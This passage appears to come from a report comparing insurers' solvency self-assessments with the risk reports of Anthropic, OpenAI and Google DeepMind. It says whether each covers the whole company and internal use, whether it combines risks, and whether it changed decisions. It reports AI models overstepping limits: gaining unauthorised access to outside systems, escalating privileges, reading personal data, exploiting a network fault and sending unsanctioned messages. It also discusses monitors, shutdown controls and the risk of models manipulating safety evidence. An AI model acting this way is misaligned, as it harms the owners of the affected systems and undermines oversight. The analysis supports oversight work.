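5. Did the result change a decision?

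A document can look complete and still give poor answers, as many insurers' first ORSAs did.

### What supervisors found in insurers' ORSAs

EIOPA (2017) analysed national supervisors' findings on insurers' ORSAs after the first year of Solvency II. Most insurers had made good progress in setting up a process and giving staff responsibility for it, but the assessments themselves were weaker.

They did not always cover every risk, and many had little connection with the insurer's business model. EIOPA wanted a closer look at operational, emerging and cyber risks. Insurance groups often paid too little attention to risks from the group's own structure, such as dealings between members or the presence of holding companies. When a parent designed one process for the whole group, its subsidiaries' own ORSAs sometimes left out local risks.

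Some insurers relied too heavily on the standard formula to work out their overall solvency needs, and some left out the required comparison between the formula and their own risks. EIOPA expects every insurer to differ at least slightly from the formula's assumptions. An insurer that copied its SCR of €153 million into the ORSA would have a company-wide total without having checked whether it suited the company.

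The most serious fault was that boards made little use of the results. Directors did not seem fully involved and did not challenge important parts of the work. At most insurers, strategic decisions did not reflect the ORSA, and EIOPA concluded that this did not comply with the law.

EIOPA published counts of what supervisors had done, but not the number of insurers with each fault. By the end of 2016, 23 of the 31 national authorities had given insurers individual feedback and 20 had given public feedback. Eighteen had done both, which leaves six that had done neither, so some insurers may not have learned what was wrong with their first assessments.

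Later evidence is more encouraging, though it covers only climate risk. EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise* (2025) describes better and deeper analysis of climate scenarios in ORSAs. Many insurers now calculate the scenarios' effects, and a growing number link them to planned actions. According to GRC Report's *EIOPA Sees Progress but Flags Gaps in Insurers’ Climate Risk Integration*, the exercise covered about 85% of the market but only 26% of insurers, so it probably missed most small companies.

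Supervisors also examine their own standards. The *Aggregate Report of Peer Review of Enterprise Risk Management for Solvency Purposes* (2024), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), describes one such review, in which 67 authorities took part.

### The scope of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the closest thing to an ORSA among AI developers. When it introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026).

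Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July and sets the current rules for its company-wide reports. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication.

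Every publicly available model is in scope, as is any internal model that carries out large-scale research with full autonomy. Any other internal model is in scope if Anthropic has decided that its risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Suppose that the fictional developer with four models followed these rules, and that each model's chance of contributing to a power cut came from misaligned agents. The report would cover the flagship, the open-weight model and the small model because customers can use them. It would cover the successor only if the developer used it for fully autonomous research or judged its 0.5% risk significantly higher than the flagship's 0.4%. Otherwise the report would omit the riskiest model and cover only 0.9 percentage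 points of the cautious 1.4% total. Because models are compared one at a time, the report would also omit ten new internal models if none was much riskier than a model already covered.

Between company-wide reports, Anthropic publishes analyses of single models. It does so when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. In April 2026 it published one for Claude Mythos Preview and put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

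The policy names four threats that every Risk Report must cover:

- chemical and biological weapons of known kinds;
- novel chemical and biological weapons;
- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings;
- automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, including AI itself.

This list omits large-scale cyberattacks by criminals, although the Code requires signatories to examine them. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy, and those documents may be weaker on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints objections from the critic Nathan Calvin, who complains that the company's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

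### Mythos 5, Model 2 and all the others

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says it is 186 pages long. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Claude Mythos 5, the company's top model, and an unreleased model the company calls Model 2.

Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Model 2 appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic does not plan to release it. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. An earlier preview of Mythos scored 54.8%, so a gap of a few points on this test may not mean much.

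Under the ordinary reading of the EU rules, Model 2 would have no Model Report. Anthropic's report covers it and treats internal use as the main route by which misalignment could cause a catastrophe. It claims that catastrophic harm from customers' use is unlikely by comparison. An appendix describes how the company monitors its staff's use of the models. This emphasis makes sense because Claude writes the large majority of the code in Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

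The misalignment section covers all the remaining models in about one page. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 also had a short part on models other than the one it featured. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued in the February report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and concluded that the risk of automated research was very low for Opus 4.6 and every less capable model.

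That reasoning works for automated research, because the strongest model largely determines how much research a company can automate. It works less well for accidents. If the fictional developer showed that its successor had a 0.5% risk and that no other model was riskier, both statements would be true, but a reader might mistake 0.5% for the company's risk when the cautious total was 1.4%.

The August report also revealed a gap in safeguards that Anthropic had failed to count in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. As a result, Anthropic lowered the safety verdict it had given itself in February. An inventory listing each use of a model and the safeguards that applied to it would probably have exposed the gap much sooner.

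### Why the misalignment rating rose

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low." When it announced the later model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises those disclosures. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside firm's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access. All these models were running without their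 cyber safeguards so that testers could measure what the models could do.

The incidents did not come close to a catastrophe, and they do not show that any model was working towards one. But Anthropic's argument relies partly on its experience with earlier models and on its alignment tests, and unexpected break-ins make both less reassuring. Raising a rating because the evidence has become less certain is sound. An insurer does much the same when it reports its solvency needs as a range of €153–166 million.

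The argument behind the rating consists of eight claims expressed in words, so readers who accept all of them can still disagree about the size of the risk. Two of the claims are that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not detected, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. One reader might take these to mean a 2% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance that the safeguards would work, which leaves a 0.8% risk before the other claims reduce it. Another might take them to mean 5% and 50%, which leaves 2.5%, about three times as much.

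The scale is also coarse. Mythos Preview was riskier than earlier models, but its risk was still rated "very low", so the rating did not show the increase. A rating can also go out of date soon after other documents have relied on it. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assessed that model partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated very low. Three weeks later, the August report raised that rating.

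Opus 5 also came out nine days after the coverage date, so the August report did not have to include it. A report can include newer information, as this one did on the July incidents, but Anthropic does not promise that it will be complete. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, so Opus 5 could be on sale for almost seven months before a Risk Report has to cover it, although its system card describes its risks in the meantime. thezvi thinks even the month between the coverage date and publication is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

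### One rating for each threat

Anthropic's policy requires an overall assessment as well as an assessment of each threat, but the August report appears to contain only separate ratings. Its section headed "Overall assessment of risk" belongs to the part on misalignment. Of the four ratings, rud.is reports that those for misalignment and for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons got worse, though neither went above "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the company's best tests had become too easy for its models.

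The four ratings would be hard to add up because they rest on different kinds of evidence. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, notes that the misalignment argument is much more formal than those for the other threats. METR found that in February the verdict on automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. A "low" rating based on eight linked claims may not describe the same amount of risk as one based on a staff survey.

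Rating the threats separately also hides the connections between them. Anthropic warns in its policy that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly. According to Benzinga, AI already makes the company's AI research significantly faster, though the company does not believe the pace has doubled. If the speedup grew that large, four separate ratings could all be reasonable when published and too low a few months later.

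Under the policy, Anthropic must assess every in-scope model and may group similar ones to avoid repetition, but it doesn't have to assess the combined effect of several models in wide use. The word "quantify" in Anthropic's description of the reports overstates what the August report does, because an outsider can't add up verbal ratings or compare them with a limit.

### The outside review of the August report

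The policy requires a full external review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can also request a review of all or part of a report. Anthropic had not concluded that any model was highly capable, so the policy probably required a review in August only if the trust had asked for one.

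METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but did not change its conclusions. In a one-line summary in October, thezvi said METR questioned the report's method but affirmed that the risk was low.

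That agreement carries some weight, particularly because the reviewers were willing to criticise the method. But they judged Anthropic's reasoning on the facts Anthropic chose to put in its report, and reviewers who see only the report would have little chance of discovering a gap such as the missing filters for contractors. They also worked under weaker terms than the company's own policy sets for formal reviewers, who must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms.

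The review covered only one threat, so it could not assess the combined risk from all of them. The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Because Claude is one of the models being assessed, its review offers little independent assurance, though it might catch errors of logic. Anthropic's own policy warns that once AI can automate research, models may do much of the work behind risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence.

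### Anthropic's argument about other developers

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 dropped that commitment because, Anthropic says, the overall risk of catastrophe depends on several developers. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

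The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" that, for example, its models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, but it promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

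Every competitor could make the same argument at the same time, but Anthropic has built in some protection against its misuse. The company will say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

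In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then promptly inform the board and the trust. An insurer that worked this way would be open to the criticism EIOPA made in 2017. However, Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who may notice errors that directors would miss.

The policy sets no limit on overall risk. Each report must instead explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and the company makes that judgement after it knows the result. The misalignment rating could therefore rise in August without crossing any limit.

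The rating is hard to link to any change in Anthropic's decisions. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. It held back Model 2, but thezvi lists several possible reasons, including that the model might be specialised for internal work. Later in August, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, but in response to the incidents that had also raised the rating.

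No later Risk Report appears to have come out by late November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) also describes the whole company, but it measures progress towards the goals in Anthropic's charter and does not rate risk.

### OpenAI's account from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is organised by the stages of a model's life. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. When it allows staff to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it protects against misuse and misalignment on a larger scale. The safeguards come in four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, measures that block dangerous actions, and monitoring.

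This structure handles internal use well because it covers a model long before customers see it. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises when staff begin to use a model, since they can give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Sandboxes then protect less, and the company depends more on alignment and real-time monitoring.

OpenAI has also changed its research systems since the Hugging Face incident. Environments for training frontier models no longer connect to the live internet. A system called the Control Room can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to write a shutdown procedure. It should therefore reach models that a team has forgotten to list, such as the saved version that OpenAI found and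 shut down on 29 July. Because the models share one switch, OpenAI also needs to know what would happen if it failed.

The account contains better evidence of changed decisions than Anthropic's report does. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a fault in network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship. Both decisions affected important work, but OpenAI made them in response to an incident and a set of tests on one model, not an estimate of the company's total risk.

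OpenAI's other documents use smaller units than the company:

- **The model.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for what a model can do. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.
- **The type of risk.** OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
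- **The training run.** OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards.

A company's total risk can grow even when each training run passes its own safety test. If each run had a 0.1% chance of a serious escape, ten independent runs in a year would have about a 1% chance of at least one escape, but the safety document for each run would still show 0.1%.

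Even a simple company-wide count of incidents would help. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general of California claims in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. No court has tested that number yet. If OpenAI regularly reported its own total and its definition of an incident, the public could compare the two figures.

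### Google DeepMind's reports on Gemini

Google DeepMind works mainly one model at a time. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how the company uses automated tests together with specialist teams that try to defeat its safeguards. The documents for each Gemini model give separate results for content safety and advanced capabilities.

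When Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, it announced that it would extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. The Gemini reports are still narrower than a company-wide assessment, because they describe what each model can do and don't give the combined risk from all of Google's own uses of the models, such as the coding agent AlphaEvolve.

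### Anthropic's prospectus for investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public. Like an ORSA, the prospectus covers the whole company. Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026) reports that it runs to 335 pages without the financial statements, and that pages 26 to 120 list risks.

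Some of these had already happened. The prospectus describes four models that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one case, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. It used a password it had found to become an administrator of another organisation's system, collected more login details, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic says it informed those affected and found no evidence that the models had coordinated or tried to evade oversight.

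In the prospectus, Anthropic also describes its internal use of Claude to write code, run experiments, produce training data and check the safety of the next Claude model. It warns investors that its measures of progress lag behind events, so it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. The warning also applies to the Risk Reports, because these assessments, made every three to six months, depend on the same measures.

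The filing also discloses that Anthropic recently delayed the initial training of a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. Infobae points out that each month of delay costs the company revenue.

But a prospectus describes risks to investors. Kommersant's *Anthropic нагоняет страху* describes how the document presents possible harm from AI as a threat to Anthropic's revenue and shareholders. TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja* reports warnings about lawsuits, regulators, damage to the company's reputation, and the possibility that insurers might be unable to cover catastrophic events. Cheap insurance against such events would protect Anthropic's shareholders without reducing the danger to the public.

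Companies also use a prospectus to list everything that could go wrong, so that investors cannot later claim that nobody told them. A long list serves that legal purpose as well as a careful estimate, so companies have little reason to rank the risks or add them up. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that, despite the warnings in its prospectus, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on 19 November at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, and calls it the largest share offering on record. The day before the sale, critics published a statement about the company's risk-taking, which now has more than 1,000 signatories.

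### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessments address the weakness of reviews based on a finished report. Outside evaluators work inside the developer and see evidence for themselves. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations for a pilot. ITPro describes what each will do:

| Organisation | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Examines whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice |
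| Goodfire | Analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes what it finds |
| METR | Assesses alignment and monitoring in two studies of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training |

Depending on the task, the evaluators can see saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to researchers. Jurkovic and colleagues had none of this access for their review of Anthropic's report. Anthropic has announced its own programme for independent evaluators.

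Critics think OpenAI's version is too narrow. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

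The restriction on conversations is the more serious problem for a company-wide assessment. An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents' unsanctioned messages in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator who saw only the documents for a chosen training run probably would not have learned of the messages at the time, but one who could talk freely with that team might have.

The four tasks also divide the company by topic and by model, and nobody is assigned to combine the findings. METR could report that monitoring of the largest training run is adequate, and Transluce could find the alignment tests sound, without either assessing the risks that depend on both. OpenAI could give one of the evaluators the job of assessing those risks in a later phase. The pilot has just begun, so it is too early to know whether any finding will lead OpenAI to change a decision.

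### Answers to the five questions

The table uses the five questions from the start of the section. The first row describes insurers' early ORSAs as EIOPA found them.

| Document | Models or business covered | Internal use | Risks combined | Company limit | Changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' ORSAs in 2016 | Whole company, with some risks missing | Yes, but weak on links within groups | Yes, sometimes by copying the standard formula | Yes, set by each insurer | Seldom |
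| Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | All public models and the riskiest internal ones | Yes, in detail | No, one rating for each threat | No | Not clearly |
| OpenAI's November 2026 account | Frontier models at every stage | Yes | No | No | Reports an 11-day halt after an incident |
| Google DeepMind's framework and Gemini reports | One model at a time | Partly | No | No | Not shown |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Whole company | Yes | No, a list | No | Reports a delay of over a month in training |
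| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Selected models and training runs | Yes, within each task | No | No | Too early to know |
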